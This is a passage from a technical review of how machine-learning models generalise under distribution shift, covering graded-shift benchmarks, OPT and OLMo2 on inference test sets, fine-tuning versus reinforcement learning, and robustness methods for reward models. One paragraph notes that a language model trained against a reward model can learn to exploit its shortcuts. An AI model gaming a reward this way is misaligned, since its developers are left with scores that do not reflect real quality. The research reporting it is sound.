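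Features that survive heavy noise probably survive light noise too, whereas a digit turned by 80 degrees looks little like one turned by 20. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because impulse noise followed the low-light pattern instead of the Gaussian one when Li and colleagues tried it on digits. The experiment's design may also account for part of the loss on slightly rotated digits. Li and colleagues divided 60,000 digits between the training levels, so adding a second level left only 30,000 clean ones.

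Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's frozen, pre-trained features and compared it with networks trained on the digits from scratch. The CLIP models were slightly worse under mild and moderate rotation but much better under strong rotation. With noise, they did badly even at the lowest level. On clean digits, CLIP's ResNet-50 version matched the network trained from scratch, but at noise level 1 its accuracy dropped over 40 points more than that network's.

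Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of noise is very rare in CLIP's training data. Their comparison also favours the networks trained from scratch, which could adapt all their parameters to digits while CLIP's features stayed fixed.

### Photographs that turn gradually into paintings

Noise and rotation are easy to adjust by degrees, but snowfall and painting style are not. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, solved this with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. For each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, such as heavy snow or cartoon style, they trained an adapter, a small set of adjustments Δ to the generator's parameters θ:

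θ* = θ + s × Δ

At s = 0, the generator produces an ordinary picture of an object such as a pelican. As s rises to 2.5, the same pelican is covered in more and more snow. The generator builds a picture in many steps, and the adapter is active only for the last 75% of the steps, which keeps the animal's shape and position much the same. An automatic filter removes pictures that no longer show the right class. People who checked the remaining pictures found that about 1% still failed to show it. The benchmark has 32,028 pictures at each of six scales.

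Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of four of them, in per cent, averaged over all 14 changes:

| Model | s = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, base | 93 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 | 89 |
| DeiT3, huge | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 | 81 | 89 |
| CLIP, large | 88 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 83 | 87 |
| ViT, base | 87 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 | 81 |

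ConvNeXt and DeiT3 have the same average, but ConvNeXt is slightly ahead on ordinary pictures and DeiT3 is two points ahead at the strongest scale. CLIP has a lower average than either but is the most accurate of the four at s = 2.5.

None of these models is near chance. With 32,028 pictures, sampling error alone is about 0.2 points per score. The true uncertainty is larger because the pictures share classes and random seeds, but not large enough to explain CLIP's change from five points behind ConvNeXt to four points ahead. Bias in the filter is a more plausible explanation. Three of its four checks use CLIP's own features, so it may have removed pictures that CLIP models would have got wrong. The swap between ConvNeXt and DeiT3 avoids this problem but is much smaller.

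Dünkel and colleagues' main example is painting style. In a comparison of five designs, ViT did better than the others at low scales and worse at high ones. With cartoon style, the order stayed the same at every scale. But these rankings are based on the drop in accuracy from s = 0. ViT starts with the lowest accuracy of the five, so a small drop at a low scale doesn't necessarily make it the most accurate model there.

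Dünkel and colleagues count two models as tied if their error bars, of one standard error each, overlap. This test is lenient, because it would count two equally good models with independent errors as different about 16% of the time. They report that some of the changes in rank are statistically stable, so others may not be. They also found changes in rank across seven levels of the contrast corruption from ImageNet-C. An image generator could not have caused those changes, because the corruption doesn't use one.

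An average also hides how abruptly a model fails. For each picture, Dünkel and colleagues recorded the first scale at which a model gets it wrong. These failures accumulate gradually with snow, but with cartoon style many occur at around s = 1.5, perhaps because the models start to label the picture "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. With painting style, ConvNeXt's failures rise sharply at s = 1.5, while those of a DeiT3 model of similar size rise gradually.

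### Tuning on training data and testing further away

A user who can't test a model at the strength of shift that matters has to rely on data like the training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measured how far improvements on such data carry over to shifted data. The models in the study predict numbers, such as the strength of concrete, and give an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The study scores these intervals, so its results concern the quality of the uncertainty estimates, not the accuracy of the predictions.

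They built three levels of shift for each of seven datasets. For concrete, the levels depend on the age of the sample:

- **In distribution.** Training and test samples are a random split of those aged 28 days or less.
- **Soft shift.** Older samples are more likely to go into the test set, but both sets cover all ages. A sample one standard deviation younger than average (on a logarithmic scale) has an 82% chance of going into the pool from which the training data are drawn, and one that is one standard deviation older has an 18% chance.
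- **Hard shift.** The models train on samples aged 28 days or less and are tested on older ones only.

Five datasets have a hard shift of this kind, beyond the range of the training data. In the other two, the conditions change instead. An aircraft engine develops a new type of fault in one, and an air-quality sensor goes through its first winter in the other.

The measure is the Winkler score, for which lower is better:

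score = width of the interval + 40 × distance of the true value outside it

An interval from 30 to 40 scores 10 if the true value is 35, and 50 if it is 41. Lawal and colleagues divide the scores by the range of the target to compare them across datasets.

They tuned eight methods on each dataset, with five random seeds, which gives 280 cases. In each case they set aside part of the training data, tried several settings, and kept the one with the best score on that part. They then compared the improvement over the default settings on the held-out training data with the improvement on the test data:

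| Test data | Rank correlation between the two improvements | Cases where tuning beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Even the first two correlations are modest. Under hard shift, an improvement on the training data barely predicts whether the test score will improve. If the 280 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the last correlation would run from about −0.08 to 0.16, well below the other two values. But the cases come from only seven datasets, so the result could differ for other engineering problems. Tuning didn't necessarily do harm in the 51% of cases outside the 49%, because the search sometimes kept the default settings, which makes the two scores identical.

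Although the correlation is near zero, tuning had large effects in both directions. A Gaussian process predicts from nearby training examples, and its kernel determines how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Under hard shift, the kernels chosen by tuning made the score of one version 419% worse on a dataset about ship engines and 60% better on one about heating buildings. The share of true values inside the intervals fell from 100% to 54% on the ship-engine data and rose from 25% to 72% on the heating data. The choice of kernel matters most far from the training examples, and the held-out data contain no information about that region.

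A statistical test found no detectable difference in the methods' ranks at any of the three levels, so these results are not evidence that the methods themselves swap places. With seven datasets, though, the test could easily miss a difference. The step from soft to hard shift also removes all overlap between the test and training data on five datasets, so it changes more than the strength of the shift.

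*ODP-Bench* (2025) reports a similar loss of information for images, where one method of predicting a model's OOD accuracy became less effective as artificial corruptions grew more severe. But many such methods still worked on NICO++ and ObjectNet, which also differ strongly from the training data, so severity alone doesn't determine whether a prediction will succeed.

### Measuring the strength of a shift

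Levels of added noise can be ordered by how much noise was added. For other kinds of shift, researchers have to measure which is stronger, and their measure may have little to do with how much harm a shift does. *INCONVENIENT* (2026), a benchmark of shifts in tabular data, has several settings meant to control severity. For some settings, the models' losses rise or fall steadily as the setting changes. One setting does not control difficulty reliably, probably because changing the influence of one column also changes the influence of others.

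Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, found a larger mismatch in traffic forecasting. They tested two general forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on nine shifts, such as from weekdays to weekends. They measured severity mainly by the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. More severe shifts did not tend to raise error more. The rank correlation between severity and the rise in error was −0.47, with a p-value of 0.20, so the negative sign may be due to chance.

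This is probably because these models subtract the average of the recent readings and divide by their spread before forecasting, then reverse both steps. If every reading, past and future, falls by 100 vehicles, the forecast also falls by 100 and its error stays the same, even though the Wasserstein distance for that shift is 100.

In the San Diego traffic data, the shift to weekends was the mildest of three by this measure, at 55 compared with 93 and 142. Yet it raised Chronos-2's error by 29% and changed the order of five of the 15 pairs among six models. A simple historical average overtook both general models. The most severe shift, from peak to off-peak hours, lowered both general models' errors by about a third and changed the order of only one pair.

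Bishi and colleagues checked the weekend result by repeatedly resampling whole days. The rise in Chronos-2's error stayed between 13% and 45%, and the weekday and weekend rankings still differed. The change in TimesFM's error ranged from a 2% fall to a 20% rise, so it is less certain that TimesFM does worse at weekends.

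## Two language-model families on the same seven test sets

Weekend traffic clearly raised the error of one forecasting model but may have made no difference to the other, so the effect of a shift can depend on the model as well as the data. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained two families of language models on the same data and tested them on the same seven datasets. The largest models of the two families had nearly equal ID accuracy, but one was far ahead on one test set and the other was far ahead on another.

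### Word order and science questions

The experiments used four models from OPT, a family Meta released in 2022, and three from OLMo2, a family the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. The OPT models have 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and the OLMo2 models have 7 to 32 billion. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, then tested it on the other and on six further inference datasets. Like Mosbach and colleagues, they had the models answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the first sentence implies the second. They left out examples labeled "neither", so guessing scores 50%.

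Besides HANS, the six include RTE, a general inference dataset, and WNLI, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Another, ANLI, contains examples that people wrote over several rounds to fool the models of the time. The families differed most on the remaining two, PAWS and SciTail.

PAWS tests whether a model notices word order. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) note in *PAWS* that earlier paraphrase datasets had very few pairs of sentences that share their words but not their meaning. Swapping the two places in "flights from New York to Florida", for example, reverses the direction of travel. To make such pairs, they used software to swap words within a sentence and kept the results that sounded natural. They also translated sentences into German and back, which mostly gave true paraphrases. Human raters then labelled the pairs. PAWS-QQP, on which Tu and colleagues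 found that BERT did poorly, is the part of PAWS made from questions.

To build SciTail, Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018) combined questions from school science exams with their correct answers to form statements, such as "Stems transport water to other parts of the plant through a system of tubes." They then searched the web for sentences with similar words. A sentence about water moving up a tree through hollow tubes in the wood supports the statement, while one about pushing a cut stem into tubing under water does not support it.

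Word overlap is a useful cue on SciTail. Supporting sentences contain 67% of the statement's words on average, compared with 48% for other sentences. A simple model based on overlap scored about 70%. On PAWS, overlap is high whether or not the two sentences mean the same thing.

### OPT leads on SciTail, OLMo2 on PAWS

The table gives percentage accuracy after training on 128 SNLI examples. Each score is the average of three runs, using the saved version with the best ID accuracy from each run.

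| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.1 |
| MNLI | 86.0 ± 3.9 | 84.1 ± 5.1 |
| RTE | 70.7 ± 2.5 | 70.9 ± 1.2 |
| SciTail | 76.8 ± 2.3 | 60.7 ± 5.8 |
| HANS | 58.8 ± 5.6 | 66.7 ± 2.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 ± 1.3 | 65.4 ± 2.6 |
| PAWS | 49.7 ± 4.1 | 69.6 ± 0.9 |
| WNLI | 52.0 ± 1.4 | 73.9 ± 1.0 |

Replacing OPT 30B with OLMo2 32B raises the score by two points on SNLI and 20 on PAWS, but lowers it by 16 on SciTail. A researcher who tested only on PAWS would conclude that OLMo2 generalises better, and one who tested only on SciTail would conclude the opposite.

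There were only three runs, but the gaps are large. If the ± figures are standard deviations between runs, the gap is about four times its standard error on SciTail and about eight times on PAWS. After training on 128 MNLI examples, OPT 30B was again ahead on SciTail, by 21 points, and OLMo2 32B was again ahead on PAWS, by 18 points. With only 32 examples, the two models were about level on SciTail, but OLMo2 still led on PAWS.

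Model size doesn't explain the reversal. After training on 128 SNLI examples, the smallest OPT model scored 74.1% on SciTail, higher than any OLMo2 model, and all three OLMo2 models beat all four OPT models on PAWS.

OPT may rely more on word overlap. That would help it on SciTail and leave it near chance on PAWS. It would also fit OPT's lower score on HANS, where overlap is again a poor predictor of the right answer. Boglioni and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they could by comparing the models' answers on SciTail pairs with high and low overlap.

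SciTail's labels make its result harder to interpret. The only labels are "entails" and "neutral", and 60% of the test examples are neutral. Boglioni and colleagues say they removed neutral examples from their data. If they kept SciTail's neutral examples as an exception and counted them as "No", a model that always answered "No" would score 60%, about the same as OLMo2 32B. If they removed them, only "Yes" examples remain, and the score just measures how often a model answers "Yes". In either case, OPT's lead could partly reflect a different tendency to answer "Yes" or "No" rather than better understanding.

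The PAWS result is less open to this objection. In the part of PAWS based on Wikipedia, the only part with its own test set, 44% of the pairs are paraphrases. Always answering "No" would therefore score 56%, well below OLMo2's 69.6%. But OLMo2 may have seen some of these pairs in pre-training, since PAWS had been public for years. Boglioni and colleagues checked for such contamination, but their results were mostly inconclusive. They think the models probably hadn't memorised the test sets, because the task would then have been trivial.

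The published version adds SmolLM 3B, which Hugging Face released in 2025 and which is about a tenth the size of OPT 30B and OLMo2 32B. Boglioni and colleagues found that, with 64 SNLI examples, it beat both larger models on SNLI and on six of the seven shifted test sets. The exception was again SciTail, where it scored 63.9% and OPT 30B scored 76.3%.

The training set and test set alone aren't enough to predict how well a model will perform. When trained on SNLI and tested on PAWS, OPT 30B performed at chance level, while OLMo2 32B stayed well above it.

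### Partial correlation between test sets

Boglioni and colleagues also ask whether two OOD scores rise and fall together while one model trains. A model that is getting better at its task tends to improve on every test set, and a plain correlation would mostly reflect this. They therefore remove the part of each OOD score that ID accuracy predicts.

During training they save the model at regular points, called checkpoints, and test each one on all eight datasets. For each shifted test set d, they fit a curve f_d that predicts the OOD score from the ID score. The residual at checkpoint t is the difference between the actual score and the predicted one:

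e_d(t) = OOD score on d at t − f_d(ID score at t)

The partial correlation between two test sets is then the ordinary correlation between their residuals:

ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e_d₁, e_d₂)

The residual resembles effective robustness, but the curve comes from checkpoints of one model instead of a group of standard models.

Suppose a model has ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% at three checkpoints. The fitted curves predict 60%, 65% and 70% on test set A, and 55%, 60% and 65% on test set B. The actual scores are 61%, 63% and 71% on A, and 54%, 62% and 64% on B. Both sets of scores rise from each checkpoint to the next, and their plain correlation is 0.79. But at each checkpoint the model scores higher than predicted on one test set and lower by the same amount on the other. The residuals are +1, −2 and +1 on A and −1, +2 and −1 on B, so the partial correlation is −1.

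If robustness were a general property of a model, most partial correlations should be positive. Boglioni and colleagues found no such pattern. The table gives their values for SciTail and PAWS after training on 128 examples:

| Model | Trained on MNLI | Trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| OPT 13B | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| OPT 30B | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.93 | 0.09 |
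| OLMo2 13B | 0.60 | −0.63 |
| OLMo2 32B | 0.46 | −0.54 |
| SmolLM 3B | 0.85 | 0.83 |

All eight models have a positive value when trained on MNLI. When trained on SNLI, OPT 30B still has a positive value, but OLMo2 32B has a negative one. HANS and PAWS both penalise a model for relying on word overlap, but after MNLI training their partial correlation is 0.60 for OPT 30B and −0.49 for OLMo2 32B.

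The average correlation over all pairs of test sets shows no trend with model size. SmolLM's correlations tend to be higher than OPT 2.7B's, which could mean that newer models improve more evenly across test sets. But even SmolLM's correlations depend on the training set. All 21 of its partial correlations are positive after training on 128 MNLI examples, but nine are negative after training on 128 SNLI examples.

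These correlations are weaker evidence than the accuracies. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so a run contains far fewer independent observations than checkpoints. If there were only ten, a correlation beyond ±0.63 would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Most of the SNLI values above are closer to zero than that, so some of the apparent disorder may be noise.

The choice of curve also affects the results. Boglioni and colleagues mainly use a smooth curve, which explains 62% of the variation in OOD scores on average, compared with 45% for a straight line. Switching between the two can reverse the sign of individual correlations. For OLMo2 13B after SNLI training, the correlation between SciTail and PAWS is −0.63 with the curve and 0.97 with the line. Their first version describes the effect of this choice as minor, which may be true of the overall lack of a trend.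 They also report that partial correlations tended to be higher where the curve fitted better, so a better prediction might reveal more agreement between test sets.

A change in how often the model answers "No" could also produce a correlation. If SciTail's neutral examples count as "No", most of the correct answers on both SciTail and PAWS are "No". A model that is guessing on both test sets would be more accurate on each if it answered "No" more often.

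These results all come from one task. Boglioni and colleagues say they don't know how far the results apply to other tasks, because few have enough shifted test sets to repeat the analysis.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Studies from 2026 test newer models on more varied tasks, though none of those below repeats the partial-correlation analysis. Many compare two ways of training a model further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model produce its own answers and makes the ones that score well more likely. A common view is that SFT leads a model to memorise while RL leads it to generalise.

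*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to the comparison of OPT and OLMo2. It covers Qwen3 and Gemma-3, which received RL on the same mathematics problems. RL improved both models' mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's scores rose while the other's fell. After SFT, Qwen3 improved on knowledge and planning and got worse on most other tasks, whereas Gemma-3 got worse on every OOD task. With the same training data and tests, changing the model could turn a gain into a loss.

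Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found more agreement between models. They fine-tuned several models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written-out reasoning, checked for correct answers. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost compared with its score before fine-tuning:

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
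|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | +17.6 | +1.9 | +8.4 |
| Graduate-level science | +19.2 | +8.8 | +20.5 |
| Broad knowledge and reasoning | +12.6 | +14.3 | +27.2 |
| Following instructions | +4.7 | +1.8 | −4.2 |

Eleven of the twelve changes are gains, which is good evidence that training on one subject can help with others. The exception is that InternLM got worse at following instructions. But Ren and colleagues also found that this training made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

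The models diverged more when trained on other data. One dataset contained reasoning about Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. After training on it, all three models improved on programming and science. But on a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, the share of answers that a judge model rated helpful fell from 84.6% to 75.5% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 72.6% to 99.4% for InternLM.

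Ren and colleagues show that the length of training can also change whether SFT appears to generalise. After one pass through the mathematics data, Qwen3-14B had improved little on some OOD tests and got worse on others, including instruction following. After eight passes, it scored higher on all of these tests than it had before training. Researchers who stopped after one pass would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise. In these experiments, weaker models trained on the same data improved little or got worse, and tended to write longer answers without reasoning better.

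RL on one subject also has uneven effects on others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports results for twelve pairs of subjects, with a model trained on one and tested on the other. The guaranteed minimum accuracy, which is lower than the accuracy itself, rose in nine of the twelve. Training on mathematics raised this minimum for every other subject, but training on database queries lowered it for mathematics by four points.

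*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) offers a possible reason for such losses, based on a controlled experiment with RL. The model learned to solve familiar problems by deriving the answer. On harder problems with unfamiliar functions, it switched to trying out candidates one by one, and its accuracy collapsed. A change to the training that targeted the model's strategy restored derivation and raised OOD accuracy significantly. Derivation is a valid method and would have worked on the new problems too, so the failure didn't come from learning a shortcut in the usual sense.

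Other results favour RL more consistently. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models on one task about predicting their own behaviour and tested them on others. For both a Llama model and Qwen3-8B, RL alone gave the best OOD results, SFT followed by RL came second, and SFT alone came last. Much of Llama's drop after SFT came from gibberish or answers in the wrong format, so it may reflect narrow training on one kind of answer more than what the model knew. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that RL after SFT raised both ID and OOD scores fairly steadily on DNA, RNA and protein tasks. On the DNA task, OOD accuracy rose by about five points.

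The clearest case of a general gain comes from programming. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a model that improved on all six benchmarks after RL, by 4.7 to 20 points. Four of the benchmarks appeared after the researchers had collected the training data, so contamination through that data is unlikely. Two used different software to connect the model to its tools, and the model gained more than 14 points on each. But all six test programming, so they differ less from the training data than planning or general knowledge differs from mathematics. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, adding programming problems to Qwen3's RL data also improved its performance on programming, but not on every other task.

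## Reward models and image classifiers trained with the same robustness methods

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer. For a programming problem, running the code can provide the score. For open-ended conversation, developers often use a reward model, a language model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They train it on one collection of human preferences and then use it to score answers to other requests, so there is usually a distribution shift between its training data and the answers it scores. Hanselle and colleagues applied the same robustness methods to reward models and image classifiers and found that the best method differed between the two.

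### How a reward model learns

A reward model gives each answer a number, r. The difference between two numbers determines the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If a reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 73%. The model is correct on a pair when the answer people preferred has the higher score, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

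Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) explain in *reWordBench* why shortcuts are especially harmful in reward models. A language model trained against a reward model is rewarded for any answer that scores highly, so it can learn to exploit the reward model's shortcuts. The mathematics pairs in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, contain such a shortcut, because the correct answer always puts the result in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

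HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, contains two kinds of preferences. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how paid workers talked with a language model and compared two answers at each turn. Some workers asked for help and picked the more helpful answer, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other.

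In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) report how often small reward models chose the better answer. On dangerous requests, where refusal is the correct choice, models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were right 0.2% of the time, and those trained only on harmlessness comparisons were right 95.8% of the time. On requests that deserve an answer, the helpfulness models were right 91.4% of the time and the harmlessness models 5.8%. Models trained on both kinds of comparison were right 41.6% of the time on the dangerous requests and 63.9% on the others. Compliance with the request therefore seems to work as a cue that points to the better answer in one collection and to the worse answer in the other.

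### The methods and the choices behind them

Adding noise means training on inputs with small random changes. Mixup blends pairs of training examples and their labels, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label in the same proportions. Label smoothing moves some of each label's weight to the other classes. With ten classes and a strength of 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01.

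Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the loss on the worst data within a chosen distance, or radius, of the training data. Hanselle and colleagues implement it with a form of adversarial training, altering each input slightly in the direction that raises the loss. They also test tilting, which weights examples by their loss. A pessimistic tilt gives high-loss examples more weight because they may be rare but important, while an optimistic tilt gives them less because they may be mislabelled. GroupDRO is the strongest pessimistic tilt, applied to groups instead of single examples.

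They describe each method by three choices: which data to start from, which departures from those data to consider, and whether to prepare for the worst or the best of them. In symbols, training looks for the model h that minimises

Φ over Q in U(P) of (average loss of h on Q)

P is the starting data, U(P) is the set of distributions considered, and Φ takes the worst or best case over that set. In empirical risk minimization (ERM), P is the training set and U(P) contains only P. Mixup changes only P, by blending training images. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) keeps the training set as P, enlarges U(P) and takes the worst case. Because these choices are separate, a user can combine methods, for example by applying DRO to blended images.

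### When Mixup changes nothing

For a linear model with an intercept and squared error, Hanselle and colleagues show that

Mixup loss = (1 − 2c) × ordinary loss + 2c × (average error)²

c lies between 0 and ½ and depends on how evenly Mixup blends the pairs. The average error is the mean of the correct values minus the predictions, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The model that minimises the ordinary loss has an average error of zero, because otherwise changing its intercept would improve the fit. That model therefore minimises both terms, and Mixup does not change the result.

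This no longer holds if the model uses x² instead of x. Suppose the training points are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which the curve y = x² fits perfectly. Blending the two outer points equally gives (0, 1), which conflicts with the training point (0, 0), so a different curve fits the blended data best.

Changing the loss can have the same effect. Suppose 25% of examples at x = −1 are positive and 75% at x = 1. Logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve, predicts a 63.4% chance of a positive at x = 0.5. Mixup blends examples from the two ends, along with their labels, so the average positive share rises in a straight line between them and is 62.5% at x = 0.5. Training on these blends therefore changes the slope of the fitted curve.

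### Which method won

For the image experiments, Hanselle and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 types of corruption to the test images at five levels of severity. They used the middle level. For the reward models, they trained a small network to score conversations using an existing reward model's internal representation of each one, a list of 1,024 numbers. They trained the network on 30,331 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and tested it on the same dataset's harmlessness comparisons.

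They chose settings in three ways. ID validation uses held-out data from the training source. Same-shift validation uses separate examples of the test shift, which a user often won't have. Other-shift validation uses different shifts. They divided the corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and chose the settings for each group using the other three. Other-shift validation was not possible for HH-RLHF because it has only one shifted set.

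The table gives error rates in per cent. In the last two rows, the method or combination was chosen using the validation data, as were its settings.

| Method | Images, ID validation | Images, other-shift | Images, same-shift | Reward models, ID validation | Reward models, same-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1 | 25.1 | 25.1 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Added noise | 25.0 | 22.4 | 20.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
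| Mixup | 23.0 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 46.1 | 40.0 |
| DRO | 19.5 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| Tilting | 26.0 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Label smoothing | 25.8 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Selected single method | 24.4 | 16.7 | 14.0 | 48.0 | 38.6 |
| Selected combination | 24.0 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 47.4 | 32.1 |

DRO had the lowest error of the individual methods on images, regardless of the validation data. Added noise had the lowest error on reward models, cutting it by ten points, but made almost no difference on images with ID validation. DRO's error on reward models was only one point higher than that of added noise, a difference that means little because the reward-model results seem to come from a single random seed. DRO is therefore the best candidate for a general method in this comparison.

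The noise was also far stronger for reward models, at 35% to 612% of the typical distance between two inputs, compared with 1% to 6% for images. For a linear model, adding noise is equivalent to penalising large weights, so very strong noise may make the small network rely on the most prominent features in the 1,024 numbers. The reward model that produced those numbers had already been trained on HH-RLHF, so these features may reflect what people prefer in both kinds of comparison. The study doesn't test this explanation, and a reward model that had never seen harmlessness comparisons might respond differently to noise.

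The best method also depended on the measure. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is right 75% of the time when it is 90% confident has a gap of 15 points. With ID validation, Mixup had the lowest calibration error on both images (10.7 points, compared with 15.9 for ERM) and reward models (2.9, compared with 8.1 for ERM). With other-shift validation, DRO had a lower calibration error than Mixup on images (8.1 points, compared with 9.8).

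Combining methods lowered the error further under every validation rule, though only slightly with ID validation. The researchers measured the error on data they had not used for selection, so the gain doesn't come from choosing candidates that scored well by chance. In a check with five seeds, using all five methods together reduced the error on images from 24.6% to 16.2%, with standard deviations of 0.3 points or less. But adding more methods didn't always help. In the full set of 32 combinations, the error was 15.7% with Mixup, DRO and label smoothing, and 16.3% with all five methods.

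For reward models, same-shift validation selected one combination of methods for each of three measures. All three combinations included tilting, which alone was no better than ERM, and none included added noise, which had the lowest error of any single method. A method's usefulness can therefore depend on which other methods it is combined with.

### Opposite effects on different corruptions

DRO increased the error on some of the 19 corruptions, which an average over all of them doesn't show. To isolate each method's effect, Hanselle and colleagues compared the 16 combinations of methods that include it with the 16 that don't. DRO reduced the error on 15 corruptions but raised it by 6.2 points on changed contrast and 2.6 points on fog. Tilting reduced the error on five corruptions and raised it on four. All these effects remained significant after a correction for testing 95 effects, although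 the calculation probably understates the uncertainty.

Yin and colleagues found that training on noisy images lowered accuracy on the same two corruptions. Their explanation, that the network comes to depend on low frequencies, may also apply to DRO.

### What each validation rule costs

ID validation needs no shifted data, but it led to much higher errors. For combinations of methods, the error was 11.8 points higher than with same-shift validation on images, and 15.3 points higher on reward models. Other-shift validation removed 9.2 of the 11.8 points on images. The benefit varied between groups of corruptions, as these error rates, in per cent and averaged over three runs, show:

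| Corruptions in the test | ID validation | Other-shift validation | Same-shift validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 44.7 | 21.5 | 14.0 |
| Blur | 23.2 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Weather | 14.2 | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| Digital effects | 14.0 | 11.9 | 10.0 |

Hanselle and colleagues write that other-shift validation beat ID validation on every group, which is true of the averages. In one of the three runs, however, ID validation did better by 1.1 points on digital effects and 0.1 points on weather.

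ID validation did badly because it often left out DRO, the most useful method. DRO was in only 16 of the 36 combinations selected this way, but in all 72 selected on corrupted images. Similarly, ID validation worked well for choosing the strength of noise for the reward models, with an error of 38.8%. When it was also used to choose the method, the error was 48.0%, the same as for label smoothing. None of the methods noticeably lowered the loss on held-out helpfulness comparisons, so there was little reason to choose noise based on those comparisons.

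Selecting combinations on mild examples of the test corruptions worked much better than selecting them on clean images. At the highest severity, combinations selected on clean images had an average error of 41.8%. Selecting on the mildest version of the corruptions reduced this to 27.5%, close to the 25.4% from selecting at the highest severity itself.

### Reward models on other kinds of shift

Studies with a larger number of shifted test sets also find uneven gains for reward models. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained with a different version of DRO and tested on RewardBench. The model's score rose as the DRO radius increased to 0.2, then fell at larger radii. Much of the improvement was in reasoning, where gains on four subsets ranged from 2.4% to 23.4%.

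Wu and colleagues tried to make reward models less sensitive to wording. They trained a model to predict the human score s for an answer y to a request x, and to give a similar score to a paraphrase of the answer, y′:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

They then tested it on RewardBench examples altered in 28 ways, such as adding typing errors or changing the format of an answer. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

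| Subset | Original, standard training | Original, paraphrase training | Altered, standard training | Altered, paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |

Paraphrase training reduced the drop from original to altered examples on all four subsets. On safety, however, the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the original examples than on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues suggest this happened because the training data had no explicit safety examples. But the data had no explicit coding or arithmetic examples either, as they acknowledge, and accuracy on altered reasoning examples still rose.

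The clearest reversal comes from Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained large reward models on preference labels produced by a smaller one, to study how a weaker system might supervise a stronger one. Their method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty for moving the large model's internal features away from their pre-trained values. They compared it with standard training and with SEAM, in which the large model writes reasons for and against each answer's label and the small model makes the final choice. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after training on HelpSteer3, a collection of helpfulness preferences:

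| Model | Training | HelpSteer3 (ID) | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | Standard | 75.7 | 68.7 | 54.4 |
| Llama, 8B | ANCHOR | 77.6 | 71.8 | 61.2 |
| Llama, 8B | SEAM | 58.4 | 70.1 | 62.9 |
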